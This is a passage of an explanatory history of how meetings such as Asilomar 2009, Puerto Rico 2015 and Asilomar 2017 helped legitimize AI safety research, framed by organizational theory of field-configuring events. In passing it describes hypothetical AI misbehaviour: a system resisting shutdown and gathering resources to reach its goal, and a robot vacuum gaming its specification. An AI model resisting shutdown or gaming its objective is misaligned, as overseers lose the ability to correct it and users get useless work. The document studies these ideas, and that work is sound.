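# How conferences and summits legitimized AI safety as a research field

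## How can a meeting make a research field legitimate?

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it concerns three dangers: misalignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend; misuse, in which people use a capable system to cause harm; and loss of human control, in which people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, design training methods that make systems behave as intended, and look for ways to detect when that training has failed. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s, as organizations started using AI systems in practice. It first focused on alignment, or how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. It grew out of the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated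 very general AI as a possible threat to human existence. It now also covers the technical side of governance and the safety of whole systems in use.

A neighboring field, AI ethics, studies harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two fields. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a simple definition that counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, including work on biased algorithms and privacy. The paper also presents evidence that people in the field often talk and act as though such work were outside it or at its margins. The list of three dangers above follows that narrower, everyday usage.

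In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers recommended telling the public that loss of control over intelligent machines was unlikely. By 2025 AI safety made up about 6% of the papers at the main AI conferences, and governments had held summits on it. There were many private meetings, conference workshops, open letters and diplomatic gatherings in between. These may have brought about the change, but AI systems also became far more capable over the same years, which might have changed minds without any meetings. Scholars of organizations have a theory of how much a short gathering can change a field, which they developed by studying cases outside AI, including ear implants, literary prizes and the Olympic Games.

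### Fields and legitimacy

A field is a set of people and organizations that recognize one another as working on the same thing, with shared terms, venues and standards. The idea goes back to the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who in 1983 defined a field as organizations that, taken together, "constitute a recognized area of institutional life" (quoted in Schüßler, Grabher and Müller-Seitz, *Field-Configuring Events*, 2015). Recognition matters here because three laboratories that do good work on the same problem without knowing of one another are not yet a field.

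Lampel and Meyer (2008) argue in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* that this recognition grows through contact. People meet occasionally at first, then more often. Once contact is dense enough, lasting structures appear, and participants begin to see the field as a whole and themselves as members of it. They invest time and money in the field in the hope of later returns, and this investment adds to its legitimacy.

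Legitimacy is the general perception that an activity is proper and worth doing by the standards of those who judge it. According to *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026), organizational researchers use the concept to explain how organizations win support and secure the resources they need to grow and survive. For a research field, these resources are grants, jobs, students and space in journals.

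Most of this literature starts from Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, who distinguished three kinds:

- *Pragmatic* legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the audience. A company that sells a chatbot has a use for research that stops the chatbot from giving customers dangerous advice, whatever its managers think about the far future.
- *Moral* legitimacy rests on approval. People judge the work to be the right thing to do, whether or not they gain by it.
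- *Cognitive* legitimacy rests on familiarity. The work makes sense to people, and they take it for granted. Nobody who applies for a grant in cancer research has to begin by arguing that cancer is a real problem.

These can come apart. Managers may pay for research because it serves them while professors down the road still think it silly.

Suchman later returned to the concept with Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues in *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), which warns against the word "desirable" in the 1995 definition because it confuses legitimacy with status. A topic can be entirely respectable and still rank low, as many academic topics do. "Worth doing" therefore means only that a sensible person could spend a career on the topic.

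The other refinement replaces a yes-or-no verdict with four states. An organization is "accepted" when nobody has recently thought to evaluate it, "proper" when somebody has evaluated and approved it, "debated" when its judges disagree, and otherwise "illegitimate". Deephouse and colleagues give the example of an old food company. Shoppers accept it without evaluating it. The state periodically inspects its factories and finds them proper, which is a less secure standing because the next inspection could fail. As the example shows, legitimacy always depends on who is judging. The possible judges include governments, the media, investors, social movements, individuals and other organizations in the field, each with its own routine for reaching a verdict. A research field is judged by reviewers, hiring committees, funders, companies and ministries, and it may have won over the ministries while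 the reviewers still disagree.

### Field-configuring events

Lampel and Meyer gave the name "field-configuring event" to a short gathering of people from different organizations that shapes how a field develops. Trade shows, professional conferences, technology contests and award ceremonies can all qualify. Lampel and Meyer list six defining characteristics:

1. The event brings people of different professions, organizations and regions to one place.
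2. It is short, usually between a few hours and a few days.
3. It leaves unstructured time in which people can talk face to face.
4. It includes ceremony and a degree of theater.
5. Participants exchange information and work out together what it means.
6. Participants come away with contacts and reputations that they can use elsewhere, for other purposes.

The list excludes open letters if it is applied strictly, because the people who sign one need never meet, though a letter can spread reputation and shared meaning in much the same way. Almost any well-attended conference fits the list if it is applied loosely. Schüßler and colleagues acknowledge that critics often complain that the concept lacks focus and so explains little.

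Events differ in how much authority they have over a field, which Lampel and Meyer call their field mandate. The mandate is strong when key actors formally let the event decide something, or when the event has a near-monopoly on legitimacy in its area. Their examples are the annual meetings of the American Bar Association and the Grand Challenge, a contest for self-driving vehicles run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. An event with a weak mandate mainly lets people meet. It can still matter a good deal, but its influence comes through pairs and small groups who start projects together, not through decisions made by the meeting as a whole.

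The role of events also changes as a field ages. In an emerging field, participants use them to set standards, define practices, fix vocabulary and position the field relative to its neighbors. Lampel and Meyer cite the first investment conference on nanotechnology, which turned a scientific specialty into a recognized commercial sector. In a mature field, members mostly use events to refine shared beliefs, defend the field's boundaries and hold ceremonies that confirm its norms. Later scholars call this field maintenance and have found it mainly in event series, which can recur for years without changing the field's rules.

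### Why it matters who is in the room

*Field-Configuring Events as Temporary Sites for Institutional Change in Sport*, a study of sports regulation by Read, Skinner and colleagues, borrows a distinction that helps explain why bringing people together can change what they regard as legitimate. A first-order judgment is a person's private view of whether something is legitimate. A second-order judgment is that person's estimate of what everyone else thinks, based on the news, colleagues and who speaks up. Second-order judgments predict behavior better because people who voice an unusual opinion risk their reputations.

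Suppose forty researchers each privately think a question deserves study, but none of them works on it because each believes the other thirty-nine would laugh. If they meet and two of the best known say they take the question seriously, all forty could change their behavior without changing their private opinions. A meeting can also have the opposite effect. When a panel of eminent people agrees in public that a worry is groundless, the worry becomes riskier to hold.

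The organizer of a meeting cannot count on controlling how it affects legitimacy. In 1998 French customs officers arrested staff of the Festina cycling team at the Tour de France over performance-enhancing drugs. Juan Antonio Samaranch, president of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), made matters worse by remarking that the definition of doping might need another look. To repair the damage, the IOC called a conference in Lausanne for February 1999, where it planned to propose its own anti-doping agency. Two months beforehand, news broke that IOC executives had taken bribes over the choice of Salt Lake City for the 2002 Winter Olympics. About 580 people attended the conference, including officials of governments that wanted tougher rules but had until then worked together only in regional groups. These officials discovered how many of them agreed, vetoed the IOC's agency and forced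 the IOC to share control, which cleared the way for the World Anti-Doping Agency.

Read and colleagues draw two lessons from 624 newspaper articles and archival documents. First, an organizer whose own legitimacy is in doubt at the time may fail to defend the existing order. Second, like-minded people who find themselves together can signal their agreement to everyone else. Because the study covers a single, dramatic case, these lessons are better treated as hypotheses.

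Lampel and Meyer had already warned that events often miss their organizers' aims, and that gatherings not meant to influence a field sometimes redirect it. In one of their examples, from the 1990s, a loose network of traveling consultants called the "Circuit Riders" helped American charities with their computers. Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, wanted to turn this work into a proper field. From 1998 he held planning meetings to win over the large foundations, leading up to a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, to launch a national strategy. The field did form, but under someone else, after the foundation officers at the conference withdrew their backing from Stuart and gave it to a rival, Npower, which Lampel and Meyer describe as a subsidiary of Microsoft.

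### A worked case: cochlear implants

The closest case to the making of a research field is Raghu Garud's 2008 study of cochlear implants, which let some deaf people hear by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve. In the 1980s, a design with a single electrode competed with one that placed several along the inner ear. Because different positions along the inner ear correspond to different pitches, the second design could in principle convey more of the detail in speech.

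Regulators wanted cochlear implants to be safe and effective, but those criteria did not settle which design was best. A single short electrode is simple and disturbs less of the inner ear, so its makers had an interest in emphasizing safety. Makers of the more elaborate device had every reason to emphasize efficacy, and to measure it by how much speech a patient could follow. Lampel and Meyer, citing earlier work by Garud and Rappa, describe the general pattern: public bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health issue broad guidelines that allow conflicting readings, and each company promotes the reading that suits its own product. The companies were fighting over how to measure a good implant, and the choice of measure would strongly influence which device won the market.

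Garud followed the dispute by attending the conferences. The two camps clashed bitterly at the 1985 meeting of the American Academy of Otolaryngology, the association of ear, nose and throat surgeons, and again in 1987 before the specialists of the American Speech Language and Hearing Association. Neither meeting ended the dispute. In Lampel and Meyer's terms, both had a weak mandate on this question, because they gave the rivals an audience but nobody present had the authority to settle it.

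A third conference settled the dispute in favor of the design with several electrodes. The National Institutes of Health convened the meeting and called it a consensus conference, a label Lampel and Meyer call euphemistic. The design became the technological standard and remains so.

The conference that settled the matter was the one backed by a public authority, as the idea of a strong mandate predicts. But the earlier, inconclusive quarrels probably deserve some of the credit, because by the third meeting the people who cared about implants had heard both cases and knew what the choice was.

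However, the design with several electrodes may simply have worked better, and surgeons and patients might have found that out within a few years without a consensus conference. Garud's evidence shows in detail how the argument went, but it cannot show what would have happened without the third meeting. At a minimum, the conference settled the question in public before the market had finished settling it.

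### Newcomers and a changed story

In Garud's case, the people who fought were all insiders who made, fitted or studied implants. A diplomatic conference can let in people who had no part in the earlier discussion. Hardy and Maguire (2010), in *Discourse, Field-Configuring Events, and Change in Organizations and Institutional Fields*, studied the United Nations conference that led to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a treaty that set new global rules for several dangerous chemicals. Surprisingly, the negotiators made an exception that allowed continued use of the insecticide DDT, which had been the most notorious of these chemicals since the 1960s.

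The exception was made because of malaria. Public health specialists, who had not been central to the regulation of chemicals, argued that spraying DDT indoors kills mosquitoes and saves lives in poor countries. Their story was about sick children rather than the poisoned wildlife of the accepted story. At a gathering of this kind, people talk in many places at once, including the plenary hall, the corridors, side meetings and the press, and in each of them they write, circulate and read texts. According to Hardy and Maguire, a story that had no hearing in the old venues could be told in these new ones, and enough of it reached the final document to change the rules. They name three mechanisms by which such stories then change a field and its organizations: roughly, domination (a text binds people), interpretation (people read it in their own way) and translation (people carry it into their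 own settings).

The case is suggestive for AI safety, which in its early years was also a newcomer with an unfamiliar story. But the health specialists at Stockholm were talking about a disease that already killed large numbers of people every year. The early advocates of AI safety were warning about systems that did not yet exist, and such warnings are much harder to get into a treaty.

### Three tests

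Nobody appears to have applied the theory of field-configuring events to AI safety as a whole, so there is no earlier study to check this account against. Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, applied the sociology of fields to AI, but studied how AI technologies win acceptance in the areas where people use them, with facial recognition in the United States as the example. Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and traced the community's influence to close networks and shared jargon. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, examine how the government summits should be designed: who should host them, who should set the agenda and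 how often they should meet. The study of AI safety as a field is still young. The Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop*, which aimed to bring together scholars who map and criticize the field, took place only in October 2026.

The theory also calls for some caution. Researchers have favored events with strong mandates, such as the Olympics and the Grammy awards, and have tended to study one event, or one series, in one field, as Schüßler and colleagues point out. People seldom write case studies of conferences that led to nothing. Theory built this way will overestimate the effect of the average conference, so anyone who uses it needs questions that can show when a meeting had little effect. The cases above suggest asking who gained standing, what spread beyond the meeting, and what would not have happened without it.

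Standing comes from the last item on Lampel and Meyer's list, the reputation that people can use elsewhere, and from how people interpret one another's opinions. A gain in standing shows in how others treat someone after the event, such as through invitations, appointments, or a hearing from officials who had not returned their calls. Participants can also lose standing, as Stuart did at Kykuit and the IOC did at Lausanne, and sometimes the hosts are the ones who lose it. People may gain standing with one group but not another, so a researcher whom ministers now consult may have gained none with the reviewers of a scientific journal.

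One test of a meeting is whether it produced something that outlasted it, such as a text, money, posts or organizations. Lausanne produced a declaration and, in time, an agency. Stockholm produced a treaty with an exception in it. Such results can be checked easily, and they separate consequential meetings from merely pleasant ones. A declaration that obliges nobody to do anything counts for less, however, because it is easy to sign. The test also undervalues events with weak mandates, whose main product may be two people who met there and founded something three years later. The only remedy is to trace particular projects and organizations back to the people who started them.

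The hardest and most important question is what would not have happened without the event. Lampel and Meyer stress that fields produce events as well as being shaped by them. A growing field holds more conferences, so growth after a conference proves little. Lausanne shows how the question can be narrowed. Before the conference began, the IOC had proposed an anti-doping agency, European governments had begun to work together, and the scandals had done their damage, so some kind of agency would probably have been created anyway. But it is difficult to imagine governments from several continents finding one another in time to take part of the control away from the IOC without the conference. The meeting therefore influenced who ran the agency much more than whether one existed.

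To judge whether a meeting caused a change, researchers can check what people had already planned, whether the trend shifted at the date of the event or was already rising, and what happened in comparable countries or disciplines that held no such meeting. For AI safety, the main rival cause is progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced this kind of AI to a mass public, in November 2022, and the first government summit on AI safety followed a year later. Whether that summit deserves credit for a new policy depends on what ministers would have done without it, after a year of reading about ChatGPT.

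## Why did a 2009 meeting dismiss the worry and a 2015 meeting fund it?

In February 2009 and again in January 2015, leading AI researchers met privately and discussed, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, helped organize both meetings, and several of his colleagues attended both. The 2009 group thought the danger unlikely and suggested reassuring the public, but the 2015 group signed a letter calling for safety research. Within ten days of the 2015 meeting, one of its attendees, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, promised $10 million to fund that research.

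The 2009 and 2015 meetings are the closest thing to a natural experiment in the history of AI safety. A natural experiment is a comparison that arises without a researcher arranging it. This one is flawed because the hosts, guest list and program all differed, and AI had changed a good deal between the two meetings.

### The outsiders' own events

For decades, AI researchers had little patience for asking what would happen if they succeeded. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) traces this to the field's disappointments. Early programs that worked in the laboratory failed in everyday situations, so researchers gave up on building a whole mind and worked on separate abilities such as vision and speech. They came to see talk of machines smarter than people as silly.

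That left the subject to others. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than its makers could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the idea as the Singularity. Bostrom began writing about its dangers in the 1990s, mostly for transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he looked forward to people merging with machines. That year Bostrom founded an institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute began operating in Silicon Valley.

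Starting in 2006, the Singularity Institute ran public conferences called the Singularity Summits. These gave the outsiders little standing among AI researchers, but at least one argument from the summits reached them. At the 2007 summit, Steve Omohundro argued that a system working toward almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal. In 2015, a research agenda in the AI researchers' own magazine cited his talk.

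The Summits and Kurzweil's book also helped provoke a response from Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz compared the appeal of the new technological prophecies to that of the Rapture. He said researchers would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati".

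### Asilomar, 2009

Horvitz set up a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and chaired it with Selman. AAAI lists 25 members, 19 of whom met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California. Only panel members attended, and nearly all of them were prominent AI researchers. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Vinge were not there, so the panel judged their ideas from their writings.

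*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports the conclusions of three subgroups. The one on shorter-term challenges wanted more research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to people, and on defenses against criminals or hostile governments who might build learning into computer viruses. Another, on ethical and legal issues, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people respond to a machine that appears to care about them but has no feelings.

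The subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" considered loss of control. After reviewing the literature on the intelligence explosion, its members were skeptical of that idea, of a coming singularity, and of "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer-term problems.

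Yet the panel was more dismissive of the danger than of the research. Its members saw value in better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do. Some wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out through technical work how likely one was and what risks it carried. David McAllester, who led the subgroup, later told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty of safety for fifty years. "That feels like hubris to me," he said. Selman remembered the general mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

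The choice of Asilomar recalled a 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Horvitz and Selman shared that meeting's goal of social responsibility and wanted a report as crisp as the biologists' one, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists faced an emergency because they had only recently learned to modify genetic material and the work was moving fast, and they met during a moratorium on it. AI, by contrast, had advanced gracefully, and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs' case for calm thus rested partly on the pace of AI progress, which could change.

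The meeting did not work well as reassurance. The New York Times put the words "Scientists Worry" in its headline and opened its story with researchers debating limits on their own work. One participant, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, told the paper that the meeting had changed his thinking, but he now wanted to speak out about the amount of data that companies and others collect on people's lives. The final report seems never to have appeared. AAAI's page on the panel lists only a report from the chairs, slides from a briefing and the newspaper story.

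The 2009 meeting looks weak by the three tests of standing, lasting products and counterfactual effect, even though the profession's own president had convened it. It gave the outsiders no standing, brought in no funding and probably changed few opinions, since most AI researchers were already skeptical. It may have made the subject riskier for a young researcher to take up, but nobody seems to have measured that. It did leave a credential and a text, and the organizers of the 2015 meeting used both.

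### Puerto Rico, 2015

The host in 2015 had far less formal authority than AAAI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was an all-volunteer organization less than a year old, whose founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. FLI made up for this by recruiting established figures to help organize the meeting. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organizing committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought a year earlier; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It also lists Horvitz and Selman, both as co-chairs of the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures. Because they had led the 2009 meeting that doubted the danger, their involvement could lend respectability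 to a meeting that took it seriously.

About 80 people came to San Juan from January 2 to 5. At least five had sat on the 2009 panel: Selman, Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and David Parkes. This time the outsiders came too. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list Yudkowsky's colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), Google's general counsel, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, economists, philosophers and Vinge. "These are not people who are usually in the same room," Tegmark told The New Yorker, and someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

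The organizers of the 2015 meeting admitted no journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, which made it less risky to say something that might sound foolish in print. They also scheduled the most contentious subject late. Saturday covered overviews and AI's effects on the economy, and Sunday morning covered how and when researchers might build human-level AI. In the program, the organizers explicitly deferred questions about machines' goals to the Sunday afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke. On both days participants had more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussions on the beach. According to Tegmark, people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

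The 2015 meeting also had an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which essentially everyone had signed by the end, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported over 70 signers on January 11, including Horvitz, Russell, Norvig, the founders of DeepMind and Dietterich, by then president of AAAI. Publishing the names could show the rest of the profession, and not only the people at the meeting, that these researchers took the worry seriously.

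### An agenda that both camps could use

The letter was based on *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote with input from the participants. It begins with short-term priorities that few people could object to: forecasting which jobs machines will take over, settling who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and protecting privacy. It then sets out four problems for computer scientists.

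- *Verification* asks whether engineers built the system right, in the sense that someone can prove it has the properties they specified.
- *Validity* asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could dump out its dirt and clean it up again, forever. It would meet its specification perfectly and be useless.
- *Security* concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
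- *Control* concerns what people can still do once they find that they built the system wrong.

The long-term part of the agenda applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. Validity becomes the problem of giving a powerful machine goals that match human values. Control becomes the problem Omohundro had raised at the Singularity Summit, that a machine pursuing a goal has reason to resist being switched off. A specialist in verifying ordinary software could recognize her own work in the first half and see that the strange-sounding questions in the second half were extensions of it. This was a clever way to make an unfamiliar subject familiar. Readers also had to believe very little. Russell and colleagues compare the research to home insurance, which makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible.

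Russell and colleagues call the agenda "a natural continuation" of work such as the 2009 panel's, and quote the panel's report at length. Horvitz and Selman had reported skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control. Russell and colleagues quote the skepticism about the explosion and replace the other two with an ellipsis. They give the sentences that recommend more research in full, but stop just before the suggestion to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely. Nothing they quote is false, but someone who knew the panel only from this passage would take it for an early ally with a few reservations. Hardy and Maguire, in their study of the Stockholm Convention, called this mechanism interpretation.

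The 2009 report already contained much of the short-term agenda, including machines that explain themselves, the handover of control, liability and criminal misuse, as well as a call for better verification. The bigger changes by 2015 were in what researchers were willing to say publicly about the long term and whether anyone would pay for the work.

### Had minds already changed?

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk in the Sunday session, Selman said the general feeling in 2009 had been that developments deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers", which had happened before the San Juan meeting.

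The main reason Selman gave was that machine perception was finally starting to work. Researchers had spent half a century developing methods for reasoning, planning and search that relied on a description of the machine's surroundings, which nobody could supply. Selman said that even Stanley, the Stanford University self-driving car that competed in the desert in 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once machines could see and hear, engineers could connect those methods to the world, so a single advance promised to make many others possible.

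The advance came from deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from huge amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This probably unsettled researchers as much as the results themselves did, because after failing to foresee their field's biggest success, they had less reason to trust their own forecast that the danger was remote. The New Yorker gives the example of Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio was unimpressed by the captions and thought the system did not understand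 what it saw, but two months after the announcement he was in Puerto Rico.

Selman was only one witness and surveyed nobody, and scientists generally prefer to think that evidence changed their minds, not time spent with colleagues. But few people were better placed to compare the two meetings, and other facts fit his account. Opinion was already moving before the 2015 meeting. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, in 2014. By the time the participants' biographies were written, Stanford had started a One Hundred Year Study of AI, with Mitchell on its standing committee and loss of control among its topics.

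FLI gives a different account. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the conference, and that by the end essentially everyone had signed a call for AI to be robust and beneficial. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the organizers chose the guests and such a call is hard to refuse. Both a 2015 participant and the 2009 panel could have signed it while thinking an intelligence explosion very unlikely.

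The meeting could supply a direction. Selman told the audience that although more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, they had "no consensus on what should be done". The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he thought, but could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behavior or as separate modules that monitor them. The agenda turned such suggestions into a list of projects. Deep learning probably made researchers willing to consider the danger, and the meeting gave them a respectable and fairly undemanding way to act on it together.

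### Musk's money

Without a funder, the agenda might have had as little effect as the 2009 panel's recommendations. Musk's $10 million is often treated as a result of the conference, and he gave the conference as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, adding that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

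Musk had been worried about AI for some time before the 2015 conference. Metz (2018) recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That November, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner with Facebook's AI researchers, who tried and failed to talk him out of his worry. The introduction to an online copy of the *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI AI research grants* also names the book as part of his motive. He would quite likely have spent money on the problem even without the conference. The conference probably determined when he gave it, through whom, and to what kind of person. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical AI research, with the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

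FLI then issued the field's first formal call for research proposals. It received nearly 300 applications and in July 2015 chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The winners included several members of the 2009 panel, among them Dietterich, Selman and Manuela Veloso. Dietterich's project was about systems that notice situations their designers did not foresee and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. FLI interpreted safety broadly and also funded work on autonomous weapons and the economy.

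The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research center shared between Oxford and Cambridge. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), it would make his institute the world's largest working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. His was the most visible gain in standing from these meetings. The profession had discussed his subject without him six years earlier, but now he was speaking to its leaders and running a center on a grant for which they competed too.

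GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains Open Philanthropy's decision, reports that FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals, possibly because the money did not justify the effort. This may be part of why deep learning was under-represented in the program, which was unfortunate because deep learning was what had changed people's minds.

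Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after a year and a half. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or taken part in. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw this area for the foundation, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were promising and unlikely to have happened without the program. But eight grants went to people and organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and he thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.

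The review also mentions a worry that some applicants may have described their existing research as safety research and carried on as before. Many of the three-year projects received an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected a single graduate student to cost, so the grants probably didn't redirect many careers.

Dewey was not a neutral judge of the program, since he had helped FLI run it and had written the research agenda with Russell and Tegmark. FLI staff also checked his review before publication. These ties make the review's doubts more believable than its praise. Dewey wrote that the program increased the "perceived legitimacy" of AI safety research, but he gave no measurement and admitted he was uncertain about the size of the benefit. There is more concrete evidence that the open letter gave the field standing with the US National Science Foundation, which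 had sent no one to the 2015 meeting. One of the foundation's program directors contacted Russell, partly because of the letter, and Russell pressed for language like FLI's in a government call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him had more influence on public funders than it had supposed.

### Asilomar again, 2017

In January 2017, FLI followed its Puerto Rico meeting with one at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met. Eight members of that panel came, and Horvitz again helped to organize. According to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, there were 150 participants. The program begins with a two-day workshop at which grant winners presented results on subjects such as learning human values and verifying software (Conn 2017, in *Beneficial AI 2017*). One participant told FLI that the highlight was seeing "serious technical research into AI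 safety issues" only two years after Puerto Rico.

Metz describes a panel at the main conference in 2017 at which nine speakers, including Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, had to say whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no. The audience laughed because everybody knew he believed the opposite. The attendees in 2009, by contrast, had been skeptical of the whole idea.

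The conference is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles, which are broad and mild because of how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose them. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), FLI staff condensed opinions from existing reports on AI into a list, then surveyed participants before the conference and revised it. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, and participants then voted on each version of each one. FLI kept only the 23 principles that had at least 90% support.

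A threshold like that removes whatever people disagree about. The remaining principles covered, among other things, privacy, shared prosperity, avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, and designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values. Even then, people could sign despite serious doubts. One principle is to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Bill Hibbard, who had been in Puerto Rico, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017) that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow, since they covered only AI that had caused harm or made judicial decisions.

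Signatures came quickly, and CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 by the end of January. The signers included Hassabis, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Hawking. The list grew mainly among people outside the profession. By 2023, according to an analysis of the California State Assembly's *ACR 96*, almost 1,800 AI researchers and almost 4,000 other people had signed.

California made the clearest use of the principles. In August 2018 the California Legislature passed *ACR 215* (2018), a resolution supporting them as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for public policy. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the Senate vote was unanimous. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and places no obligation on companies, which may be why nobody opposed it. Five years later the Assembly passed a second one, *ACR 96* (2023),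 by 74 votes to none. The Senate sent it to a committee, and the legislature's record shows no further action.

Neither the principles nor the resolutions would exist without the conference, but it is harder to name anything a company or laboratory did differently because of them. Some of what looks like the conference's effect also has other explanations. For example, in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade earlier than leading researchers had expected.

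The profession remained divided after the laughter at Asilomar. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had served on the 2009 panel and was at Asilomar in 2017. In March 2018, at a private Amazon conference in Palm Springs, he argued that existing systems were far too limited to justify so much worry about superintelligence. He said the worry was still "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

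## How did AI safety enter the ordinary AI conferences?

When Etzioni called the worry about superintelligence a fringe argument in March 2018, researchers had been running AI safety workshops at the main machine-learning conferences for almost two years. Private meetings such as those in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar could show young researchers that eminent colleagues took the subject seriously, but could not give them publications.

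In most sciences, careers depend on journal articles. AI researchers instead send much of their best work to a few annual conferences, mainly NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML, ICLR and the AAAI conference. Several reviewers judge each main-track submission, and most are rejected. Doctoral students often build a thesis from a few accepted papers, and hiring committees and funders look for them too. A student who cares about loss of control over AI but cannot get papers on it accepted will probably work on something else, whatever her supervisor thinks of the topic.

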